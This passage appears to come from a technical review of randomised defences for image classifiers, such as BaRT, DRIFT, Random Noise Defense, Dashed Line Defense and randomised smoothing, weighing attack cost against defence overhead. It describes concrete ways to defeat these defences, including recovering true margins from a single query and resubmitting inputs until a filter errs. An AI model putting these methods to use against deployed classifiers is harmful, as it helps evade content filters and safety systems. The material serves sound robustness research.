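Gao and colleagues successfully attacked the resizing defence with 200 gradients per image, though its designers had thought such an attack impossible. If ten are enough on an undefended model, the defence multiplies the attacker's computation by about 20. The true factor may be lower, because Gao and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of gradients that would work.

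The single-draw attack works because the final alteration is the sum of many small steps. Random noise in the steps largely cancels out because it differs from one step to the next, while the useful part adds up. The steps must be small enough that no single draw moves the image far in the wrong direction. Gao and colleagues cut the step size by a factor of 100 for the cropping defence.

Optimisation theory gives a rough guide to the choice. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems (those with a single valley and no false bottoms), in which the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$. With $K$ samples per step, $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, and the error is of order

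$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{KT}}.$$

The first term falls only with more steps, and the second depends only on the total number of gradients, $KT$. By this formula, an attacker with a fixed total should take as many steps as possible with one sample each.

Real attacks do not follow the formula when the noise is strong. Neural networks are not convex, and the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient. If the signs are nearly random, most steps undo earlier ones, so averaging gradients before taking the sign can help. When Gao and colleagues added heavy noise to every image, attacks using 1,000 gradients in total succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of 10 samples each, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one sample each.

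Taking more samples may also be faster than taking more steps, even if it uses more computation. As Gao and colleagues point out, an attacker with enough memory can process all the samples for one step at once, whereas each step has to wait for the one before.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Later designers responded to EOT by adding more randomness. In 2019, Edward Raff and colleagues published the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies transformations in random order and with random strengths. BaRT's transformations include blurring, added noise, colour shifts, swirling, cropping and compression. Its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

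Some of these transformations, such as compression, involve rounding and have no useful gradient. To attack them, BaRT's designers trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the imitations were poor. Each of a network's output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so it could not imitate a crop that moves pixels across a 224-pixel image.

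They rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The model labelled 88.1% of unaltered images correctly. The imitation method reduced accuracy to 52.3%, ignoring the transformations when computing the gradient reduced it to 36.5%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25.2%. All three attacks took 40 steps, so the stronger attacks did better because their gradients were more accurate, not because they searched for longer.

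Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could, using an automatic search to tune the transformations and leaving out those without usable gradients. The table compares it with two adversarially trained models that use no randomness.

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random transformations, no attack | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Random transformations, standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
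| Random transformations, new attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial training, no randomness, under attack | 45.3–46.9% | 33.2–37.1% |

On Imagenette, standard EOT made a nearly defenceless model look robust. Using more samples did not correct this, since robust accuracy at 200 steps stayed between 74% and 77% whether the attack used 5, 10 or 20 samples.

The new attack succeeded largely by reducing the noise. It averages the model's raw scores over the draws before calculating the loss, and gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that tend to agree between draws. It also uses momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones, which averages over time as well as over samples. The attack left 51% accuracy without momentum and 23% with momentum alone. Applying the transformations in the same order for all the samples within a step makes the average slightly wrong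 but less noisy, and this cut robust accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%.

The new attack still needed more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off. At 10 samples per step, that is over 10,000 gradients per image, about 1,000 times the ten used against an ordinary model. The defender runs the model on 20 transformed copies of each image and averages the results, which gives an overhead ratio of at least 20. The defence also loses about six percentage points of accuracy on unaltered Imagenette images. The thousandfold increase in the attacker's work is large relative to that overhead, but it starts from only ten gradients, and a modern graphics card can probably compute 10,000 for a network of this size within minutes.

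The noise also hampers the defender's training. Sitawarin and colleagues tried combining random transformations with adversarial training, which requires attacking the model throughout training. They could run these attacks for only 50 steps, far too few to produce strong examples. Robust accuracy rose to just 8.7% on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 it reached 41.3%, still below what adversarial training achieved without the randomness.

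These tests left out the transformations without usable gradients, so they do not show how well the original BaRT would hold up. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked a version that included them, using averaged gradients and momentum. On CIFAR-10, their summary gives robust accuracies of 3.4% with one transformation, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten, but the strongest attack in their detailed results lowered the ten-transformation figure to 23.2%. More transformations made the attack harder, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.4% to 92.5%.

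### Training that removes the protection

A model not trained on swirled or blurred pictures will misclassify many of them, so designers train it on transformed images to give the same answer whatever the transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because transformations that no longer affect the model's answers also no longer affect an attack on it.

They illustrate the argument with a classifier that uses a number's sign to decide which of two groups it belongs to. The groups are centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can move any number by up to 1. The defence adds a random amount with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which pushes many members of the lower group over the boundary at zero. Retraining moves the boundary to 1 to compensate. The defender can also classify the same number many times with fresh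 noise and take a majority vote.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of these still correct under attack | Correct with and without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, original boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained boundary | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The third column is Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness. It rises when the defence adds noise, falls after retraining, and returns to its starting value once voting has cancelled the noise. The last column, the product of the two before it, stays at 50% throughout. The noise makes the classifier appear more robust only because it gets more numbers wrong before any attack, and the measure excludes those. The exact tie in the last column depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker could move each number by only 0.5,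 adding noise would lower that column.

Experiments on images showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette pictures. Fine-tuning the model on transformed pictures raised its accuracy above 90%, but raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When they used strong random noise instead of transformations, forcing a particular wrong label was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards.

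Voting has the same drawback as training, and it also adds to the overhead. Gao and colleagues note that the resizing defence classifies each image once, the cropping defence about 30 times and the most heavily randomised defences 500 times or more. Using 500 inference calls per image makes the answers stable, which gives the attacker a nearly fixed target.

They accept that random transformations hinder an attacker who doesn't know them and can send only a few queries. Even then, the attacker may work out the transformations from the outputs and do the averaging privately, unless the defender keeps changing the set of possible transformations. Each defence in this section draws a new setting for every image, but always from the same distribution, so the set doesn't change.

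Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their own attacks that adding randomness had rarely helped unless there was a principled reason for it in the defence's design.

### DRIFT and the number of samples

Gao and colleagues called for defences whose randomness would survive training. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) attempt something close to this in *DRIFT*, placing one of four small filters, chosen at random, in front of an existing classifier. Training encourages the classifier to give the same label through every filter while making the gradients point in different directions. An attacker who averages these conflicting gradients should then have little consistent direction to follow.

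Training with the terms that separate the gradients raised a ResNet classifier's robust accuracy from 3.7% to 53.8% against an attack of 40 steps, with five samples per step and a limit of 4/255. But five samples is few for a defence designed to make gradients differ. Guesmi and Shafique also tested larger numbers of samples on a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier that was 80.5% accurate on unaltered photographs.

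| Limit on alteration | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Robust accuracy falls with every increase in samples. The second doubling lowers it less than the first, but still by more than six percentage points at 8/255. At 40 steps, the strongest of these attacks used 800 gradients per image, less than a tenth of what Sitawarin and colleagues needed. The figures are therefore upper bounds on the defence's robustness, and a longer attack might well lower them considerably.

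The defence has only four filters, or two bits of entropy, so an attacker may not need to sample them at random. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time, and ten draws 78% of the time. An attacker could compute the gradient through every filter at each step, which takes four gradients and leaves no sampling noise. The gradients would still conflict, so this attack might not break the defence, but it would be a better test than five random draws and would take one fewer gradient per step.

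DRIFT has very little overhead. Guesmi and Shafique measured it at 0.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.5 to 17 seconds for DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model. A defender therefore loses little by running DRIFT, even if stronger attacks reduce its advantage.

### Low overhead, untested against averaging

*MOAT* also adds almost no computation, but it protects against a different kind of attack, which increases the model's computation and may leave the label correct. Some vision transformers save computation by skipping unimportant parts of an image, and an attacker can alter the image so that the model skips almost nothing. MOAT resizes each image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, smooths it, and applies JPEG compression.

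On the larger of two models, the attack eliminated 60.6% of the possible savings without the defence and 7.5% with it. The defence's main overhead is lost accuracy, which on unaltered images fell from 83.5% to 76.5% for the larger model and from 79.0% to 67.4% for the smaller one. A more aggressive setting, with a wider range of sizes, heavier smoothing and stronger compression, cut the attack's effect to 2.3% but left the larger model only 51.4% accurate.

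These results come from an attack that does not account for the transformations. *MOAT* argues that accounting for them would require EOT and greatly increase the attacker's effort, but it reports no EOT attack. It also relies on the rounding in JPEG compression to obstruct gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had already bypassed JPEG compression in 2018 by leaving it out of the gradient calculation.

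Such an attack would probably be manageable on one graphics card. These models normally take images 224 pixels wide, so the random factor allows only about 45 different sizes. The attack in *MOAT* took 500 steps, so averaging over every size at every step would take about 22,500 gradients per image, 45 times as many as that attack used. An attack with 200 gradients and one random draw per step broke the older resizing defence, which suggests that far fewer might be enough.

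## Noise added to each query of an image classifier

A black-box attacker must query the target for every random draw it uses to average over a random defence. Noise that a white-box attacker could average away within minutes might therefore still protect an image classifier behind an online service.

### Finding a direction from two scores

Many image services return a score for every label, along with the label itself. A score-based attacker uses these to calculate a margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other:

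$$f(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} s_j(x).$$

The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. To learn which changes lower it, the attacker picks a random direction $u$ (one normally distributed number per pixel value), moves the image a short distance $\mu$ in that direction, and compares the two margins:

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

The fraction is the slope of the margin along $u$. A single estimate is poor because it covers only one direction, but the average over many random directions is close to the true gradient. NES, an early attack of this kind, typically uses 30 directions per step on CIFAR-10's small images and 60 on ImageNet's larger photographs.

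Other attacks search at random without estimating a gradient. The Square attack changes a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if the margin falls.

Both methods rely on small differences between scores. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that the methods also assume each output belongs to exactly the input sent. Adding a little random noise to each query breaks that assumption.

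### Random Noise Defense

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a defence that adds fresh, normally distributed noise of size $\nu$ to every query. The attacker's estimate becomes

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent random draws. Over short distances the margin changes roughly in a straight line, so the top of the fraction is approximately

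$$\mu\,\nabla f\cdot u + \nu\,\nabla f\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The attacker wants to measure the first term. The second term is noise, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ times that of the first, where $\alpha=\nu/\mu$ is the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's.

A random-search attacker needs only the sign of the difference. Under the same straight-line assumption, the chance of getting this sign wrong is $\arctan(\sqrt{2}\,\alpha)/\pi$, which agrees with a formula that Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) derive in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker is wrong 30% of the time when $\alpha=1$ and 48.9% of the time when $\alpha=20$, which is barely better than chance.

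For attacks that estimate gradients, Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected number of queries, of order

$$\left(\alpha+0.707\right)^2\frac{d^3L^5R}{\varepsilon\delta^2}.$$

$d$ is the number of pixel values, $L$ limits how fast the margin can change, and $R$ is the largest alteration allowed. The attacker chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which set how accurate the search must be. Only the first factor depends on the defence. It makes the bound $(1+\sqrt{2}\,\alpha)^2$ times as large as it is for a model without noise, or about 860 times as large for $\alpha=20$.

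An upper bound guarantees that the attacker will need no more than this many queries to reach a point where the margin is nearly flat. It does not prove that the attacker will need that many, since the same method may finish sooner and another method may be better. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this criticism in *Dashed Line Defense* and note that a defender needs a lower bound. The *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) call the expression a lower bound, but the proof establishes only an upper one.

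### The attacker can take larger steps

The defender sets $\nu$, but the attacker sets $\mu$ and can lower $\alpha$ by probing further from the image. Qin and colleagues ran NES with three probe sizes against a CIFAR-10 classifier with $\nu=0.02$ (about 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale), limiting each attack to 10,000 queries. The last column below gives the attack-cost ratio, counting each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

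| Probe size $\mu$ | $\alpha$ | Increase in the bound | Attacks that failed | Average queries when successful | Attack-cost ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 200 | 80,600 | 68.8% | 1,660 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 858 | 48.4% | 1,448 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 15 | 6% | 693 | 5 |

Using a larger probe in the attack cuts the ratio from 84 to 5. Without the defence, NES always succeeded at all three probe sizes and took 267 to 281 queries on average, so the larger probe had no drawback here. On ImageNet, however, raising the probe size $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%, because the slope over a long distance is a poor estimate of the slope nearby.

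The ratio also depends on when the attacker gives up. At $\mu=0.001$, half of the successful attacks took no more than 510 queries. An attacker who doesn't mind which images are misclassified could give up on each image after 510 queries and need at most about 2,000 queries per success, instead of 10,800. This would lower the ratio from 39 to about 7.

### Accuracy lost to the noise

Random Noise Defense requires one extra line of code and still runs the model once per request, so its computational overhead ratio is close to 1. Its main drawback is that the noise also lowers accuracy for honest users. At $\nu=0.02$, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.6% to 93.6% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 74.9% to 73.0% for an ImageNet classifier.

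The loss of accuracy can grow faster than the noise. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested the noise defence on a different CIFAR-10 classifier, which lost 0.78 percentage points of accuracy at $\nu=0.01$ and 3.44 at $\nu=0.02$. A defender therefore has little room to restore $\alpha$ by adding noise when the attacker takes larger steps.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on noisy images, which let them raise $\nu$ to 0.05 with accuracies of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning for CIFAR-10 took 50 passes through the training data.

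### Ten thousand queries, or ten thousand times M

An attacker can also use EOT, which here means sending each candidate image $M$ times and averaging the scores. Since averaging reduces the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, the attacker would have to send every image 100 times to get the same benefit as making the probe ten times larger.

Qin and colleagues tested averaging with two attacker budgets, one of 10,000 queries in total, whatever the value of $M$, and one of $10{,}000 \times M$ queries. The table shows the share of attacks that failed, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

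| Attack and images | Query budget | $M=1$ | $M=5$ | $M=10$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 × $M$ | 48.4% (1,448) | 36.1% (4,078) | 34.2% (5,763) |
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 48.4% (1,448) | 45.2% (2,528) | 44.3% (3,246) |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 × $M$ | 76.2% (2,532) | 70.5% (5,364) | 69.1% (7,582) |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 | 76.2% (2,533) | 77.5% (5,240) | 78.1% (5,658) |
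| Square, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 30.1% (380) | 16.2% (181) | 12.1% (223) |
| Square, ImageNet | 10,000 | 35.3% (93) | 20.0% (145) | 17.1% (328) |

The fixed budget is the right test when a service limits or charges for queries, because it shows whether averaging is a good use of them. Averaging is not a good use of queries for NES on ImageNet, where each step needs 60 queries. A budget of 10,000 queries allows about 166 steps without averaging but only 16 with $M=10$, which is too few even though each step is more accurate. The Square attack tries one candidate per step, so it can still take about 1,000 steps with $M=10$ and gains a lot from averaging. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten scores reduces its average number of queries per success from about 4,700 to 1,600, with each failed attack counted as using the full budget.

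The scaled budget keeps the number of steps constant, so it shows how much protection remains when the attacker has enough queries to get cleaner scores by averaging. For NES on CIFAR-10, the extra queries raise the success rate from 51.6% to 65.8%, but the number of queries per success rises more than fivefold, from about 10,800 to 57,700. Most of those queries go to images on which the attack never succeeds.

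These NES experiments used a probe size of $\mu=0.001$. On ImageNet, tenfold averaging, which took ten times the queries, lowered the attack's failure rate from 76.2% to 69.1%, whereas a tenfold larger probe lowered it to 31.3% with no extra queries. An evaluation that tries averaging without adjusting the probe size can therefore badly overstate the defence's effectiveness.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues also reported both budgets. In their tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier with noisy inputs kept 52.9% robust accuracy against a 1,000-query Square attack without averaging. With averaging at $M=10$, it kept 35.0% when the total stayed at 1,000 queries and 13.3% when the total rose to 10,000. The extra queries alone probably would not have reduced accuracy to 13.3%, since a similar version with slightly less noise kept 48.8% against 10,000 queries without averaging. Adding the noise to the network's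 internal values instead of the image helped somewhat, leaving 21.1% robust accuracy under the strongest of these attacks.

### A retest with 500,000 queries

Qin and colleagues concluded that averaging more samples brings diminishing returns, and in their NES experiments the gains beyond ten samples were small. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*. They ran the Square attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier for up to 10,000 steps with 50 samples per step, or up to 500,000 queries per image.

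When the classifier ran once per request, the noise raised robust accuracy from 36.1% to 37.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about as much, from 82.7% to 81.5%. In the 2021 experiments, adding noise to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had increased the failure rate of the Square attack by 23 percentage points. The first result came from a different model and a much stronger attack, and the attack probably explains most of the gap. Some of that attack's successes may have been lucky draws of the noise, since it had thousands of chances to find one.

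The noise looked more useful when Ali and colleagues judged success by the combined result of 50 noisy runs, which left 46.1% robust accuracy at an overhead ratio of about 50. The attacker in their test still saw scores from single runs. A service that returned the combined scores would let the attacker average out noise with one query instead of many.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the image alone and randomising the scores. A classifier first produces raw scores called logits, which it then converts into probabilities. Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits for a query by the same random positive number $m$. The highest logit stays highest, so the label never changes, but the probabilities do:

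$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

If one label is three times as likely as another, $m=0.5$ reduces that ratio to 1.7 and $m=10$ raises it to 59,049. An attacker who compares two queries with different values of $m$ can easily mistake a worse image for a better one.

The multiplication takes almost no computation, but it makes the reported confidence less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7 percentage points to between 4.0 and 4.5, depending on the range of $m$. This matters to users who act on the confidence as well as the label, as a hospital might.

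Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with the Square attack, with the attacker sending each candidate $k$ times. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries for successful attacks in brackets. For $k$ up to 10, they used 2,000 images and allowed 1,000 steps, so the query budget grew with $k$. For larger $k$, they used 1,000 images and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries.

| $k$ | Scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise, $\nu=0.02$ |
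|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40.5% (47) | 36.3% (10) | 57.0% (59) |
| 5 | 50.5% (1,287) | 41.2% (101) | 67.2% (815) |
| 10 | 55.5% (5,164) | 42.5% (362) | 74.2% (2,458) |
| 25 | 62.5% (974) | 75.7% (889) | 94.9% (1,266) |
| 50 | 72.2% (1,184) | 70.1% (1,176) | 91.4% (1,654) |
| 100 | 74.1% (2,195) | 73.2% (2,041) | 84.9% (2,181) |

The query counts in the first row are low because they come from images on which the attack succeeded almost at once. It never succeeded on the rest, so the low counts do not mean that the attack needed few queries overall. The jump between $k=10$ and $k=25$ is suspiciously large for the wider range of $m$, and for the narrower range the average number of queries fell by four-fifths even though each step took more queries. The two sets of experiments probably differed in some other way too.

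In a separate test without averaging, doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the attack's success rate by only about two percentage points. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine robustness, but the results for large $k$ suggest that the attacker was using its queries inefficiently. With 10,000 queries and the wider range of $m$, the attack succeeded on 43% of images without averaging and on 76% with $k=25$. Counting each failed attack as 10,000 queries, the attack with averaging took about 4,100 queries per success, about 36 times the 115 needed against the undefended classifier.

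An attacker may not need to average. In the threat model that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the service returns the scaled logits, which all share the same $m$. If the true logits are 6, 3 and 0, scaling might turn them into 12, 6 and 0, or 60, 30 and 0, but the gap between the top two is always half the gap between the highest and the lowest. Dividing the margin by the spread of the logits therefore removes $m$ completely, with no extra queries. The result still reaches zero exactly where the label changes, so it would probably guide a search well. If the service returned rounded probabilities instead, large values of $m$ would push all but the top one to zero, and the attacker could not recover the ratio. The experiments don't test this weakness because their adaptive attack only averages.

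### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues started from an earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which alters the scores by a fixed rule so that the margin often appears to rise when it is falling. An attacker can respond by reversing direction whenever the search gets stuck. This tactic cut the robust accuracy of one version of the defence on an ImageNet classifier from 73.4% to 22.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues present much the same attack.

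Dashed Line Defense is meant to mislead the attacker in both directions. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reports a false margin within the same interval. If the true margin lies a distance $r$ above the bottom of its interval, $b$, the reported margin is one of two values:

$$\text{high}=b+h\tau+(1-h)r,\qquad \text{low}=b+h\tau-hr.$$

Fu and colleagues used $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$. Suppose an attacker's image has a true margin of 4 and the defence reports the high value, 4.6. The next candidate has a true margin of 3, but the defence reports the low value, 0.9, so the attacker accepts it. The defence would then report a better candidate, with a true margin of 2, as either 1.2 or 3.2. Both look worse than 0.9, so the attacker rejects that candidate and the search is stuck.

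The random version reports the high value with probability $p$ on each query. The deterministic version divides each interval into thin alternating bands and reports the high value in every other band, so the same image always gets the same answer. Fu and colleagues recommend the deterministic version because an attacker can defeat the random one by sending the same image until it returns two different margins. The larger margin is the high value, which rises and falls with the true margin, so the attacker can safely follow it.

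They put the average number of queries this takes at $1+1/(p(1-p))$, or 5 when $p=0.5$. They define the count as the queries needed to see two different outputs, including the first, and for that the formula is two too high. The first query always produces one of the two values. After that, the attacker waits for the other, which takes $1/(1-p)$ further queries on average if the first was high and $1/p$ if it was low:

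$$1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1.$$

With $p=0.5$ this gives 3, so repetition triples the attacker's queries rather than multiplying them by five. This strengthens the case against the random version.

The experiments do not show this difference because none of the four search tactics that Fu and colleagues tested sends the same image repeatedly. They ran the Square attack with these tactics and 2,500 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

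| Search tactic | No defence | Input noise, $\nu=0.02$ | Dashed Line, random | Dashed Line, deterministic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 53.3% | 70.2% | 72.3% |
| Accept worse candidates half the time | 36.4% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The two versions differ by at most 2.1 percentage points here, and by less on the two other classifiers tested. With 1,000 images and one run per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

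Simulated annealing was the most effective tactic against Dashed Line Defense. It accepts worse candidates less often as their margins get worse and as the search goes on. It left 60.9% robust accuracy with the deterministic version and 58.1% with no defence, so the defence hardly hindered it. Most of the remaining accuracy is due to how slowly simulated annealing works within 2,500 queries, and a larger budget might lower both figures considerably.

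An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can also invert the formulas to recover the true margin from a single query, whether the choice between high and low is random or fixed. Within each interval, every high value lies above $b+h\tau$ and every low value lies below it. In the example, this threshold is 1.8. A reported margin of 4.6 must therefore be a high value, and the true margin is $(4.6-1.8)/0.7=4$. A reported 0.9 must be a low value, and the true margin is $(1.8-0.9)/0.3=3$. With this attack, the attack-cost ratio against a score-based attacker would be 1. The defender could keep $\tau$ and $h$ secret, but an adaptive attacker normally knows everything except the random draw, and can infer the draw from the reported margin.

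### Attacks that need only the label

Random Logit Scaling and Dashed Line Defense never change the label, so neither affects an attacker who ignores the scores. Label-only attacks typically start from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies, then shrink the alteration while keeping the wrong label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it limited, because such attacks need far more queries.

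On small images, a label-only attack can need only modestly more queries than a score-based one. Qin and colleagues found that the label-only attack Sign Flip succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried against an undefended classifier, with an average of 222 queries. The score-based Square attack had averaged 137 on a classifier of the same design. If a defence protects only the scores, an attacker who switches to Sign Flip would keep the attack-cost ratio below 2 in that setting. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where the label-only attack RayS succeeded on 93% of images with an average of 1,322 queries, compared with roughly 250 to 460 for the Square attack on the same classifier.

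Random Noise Defense hinders these attacks because its noise can change the predicted label. With $\nu=0.02$, Sign Flip failed on 54% of the CIFAR-10 images and RayS on 21%. These label changes also make the defended classifier less accurate for everyone else.

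## Submitting the same input until it succeeds

If random noise can change a classifier's label, an attacker can succeed without any search by sending the same image repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. They argue that repeated attempts make a randomised classifier easier to fool than the same classifier with fixed noise.

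### One error in a hundred tries

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent draw. It is right $N$ times running with probability $p^N$. With $p=0.99$ and $N=100$,

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37,$$

so an attacker who submits the image 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one error. If the defender instead draws the noise once and reuses it for every request, all 100 answers are the same.

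| Outcome of 100 submissions | Fresh noise each time | Fixed noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one wrong answer | 63% | 1% |
| All 100 answers wrong | practically 0% | 1% |
| Average number of wrong answers | 1 | 1 |

Fixed noise concentrates errors on fewer images without reducing the average number of errors, and an input that works once then works every time. Fixed noise is therefore worse for the defender if the attacker needs reliable success, such as misleading every camera that passes an altered road sign. Fresh noise is worse if a single success is enough, such as getting one banned picture past a filter.

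Lucas and colleagues' inequality holds only on average, though they present it as if it held for every image, because a fixed draw may be a bad one. How much the attacker gains depends on how many images have a $p$ between 0 and 1. If a classifier with 90% accuracy always gets the same images right, resubmitting them achieves nothing, but if every image has $p=0.9$, only 35% are classified correctly ten times in a row.

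### Randomised smoothing and the size of the vote

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing. This defence adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Its main attraction is a certificate, a statistical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size will change the label.

They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, then shuffled the results and divided them into votes of $n$ copies each. With $n=100$, each image had 1,000 votes. From the share of wrong votes, they calculated the chance that every vote would be correct if the image were submitted repeatedly. They also built a version that reused the same noise for every request. The randomised version was less robust than the fixed-noise version at every vote size they tried, including the 100 copies that the designers of randomised smoothing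 had used.

Voting over more noisy copies reduces the weakness because correct labels tend to outvote chance errors. Suppose there are only two possible labels and the classifier gets each noisy copy wrong 20% of the time.

| Copies per vote | Chance of a wrong vote | Average submissions until an error | Chance of no error in 100 submissions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | practically 0% |
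| 5 | 5.8% | 17 | 0.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 86 | 31% |
| 21 | 0.10% | 1,030 | 91% |

Each copy takes one inference call, so the first column is also the overhead ratio. Going from 11 copies to 21 roughly doubles the defender's work and multiplies the number of submissions the attacker needs by 12. This helps the defender much more than adding noise does against an attacker who averages, where doubling the noise only quadruples the samples needed.

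However, voting does little for borderline images. If the classifier gets 45% of the copies wrong, a vote of 101 copies is still wrong about 16% of the time, so the attacker needs about six submissions on average. An attacker who can alter the image may be able to bring the vote close to a tie. Once the classifier gets more than half of the copies wrong, adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

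Randomised smoothing can also decline to answer when the vote is close. If the classifier in the table answers only when at least 16 of 21 copies agree, the chance of a wrong answer falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 21 million, but it declines 23% of the time. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes that such a classifier will probably reject even an unaltered image at least once if someone submits it often enough.

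Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, in *Stochastic Security*, draw a different conclusion from the same chance errors. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong on average over many draws, since otherwise an evaluator may mistake bad luck for an adversarial example. With their defence, some images got varying labels when they averaged about 10 draws but were consistently classified correctly at about 150. Their definition suits a service that averages 150 draws, but each draw takes 1,500 steps of image cleaning, so every request would take 225,000 steps. A service that ran fewer draws to save computation would expose its users to the errors that the definition leaves out.

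### Three defences with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker who searches for an alteration. They used projected gradient descent to attack three randomised defences, both with their noise left random and with it fixed.

Randomised smoothing was about equally robust with fixed or fresh noise once each vote used five or more noisy copies of the input. This was surprising, because the attacker could optimise against the exact noise used in the fixed version. However, fixing the noise invalidates the robustness certificate, which depends on fresh random samples.

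The second defence adds noise to an image, then uses an energy-based model, which scores how typical an input is, to make the image look more like the training data. Its random and fixed versions gave nearly identical results, but the defence may have had little robustness to begin with. When Hill, Mitchell and Zhu attacked a classifier of this design with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it labelled only 12.6% of images correctly after ten cleaning steps.

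The third was DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image before cleaning it. Here the results differed considerably.

| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| Fresh noise each time | 88% |

The share of images labelled wrongly rose from 12% to 33% when the noise was fixed, so these figures don't support Lucas and colleagues' broader claim that fixing the noise leaves robustness unchanged. They emphasise that the fixed version keeps 76% of the robustness, and conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning.

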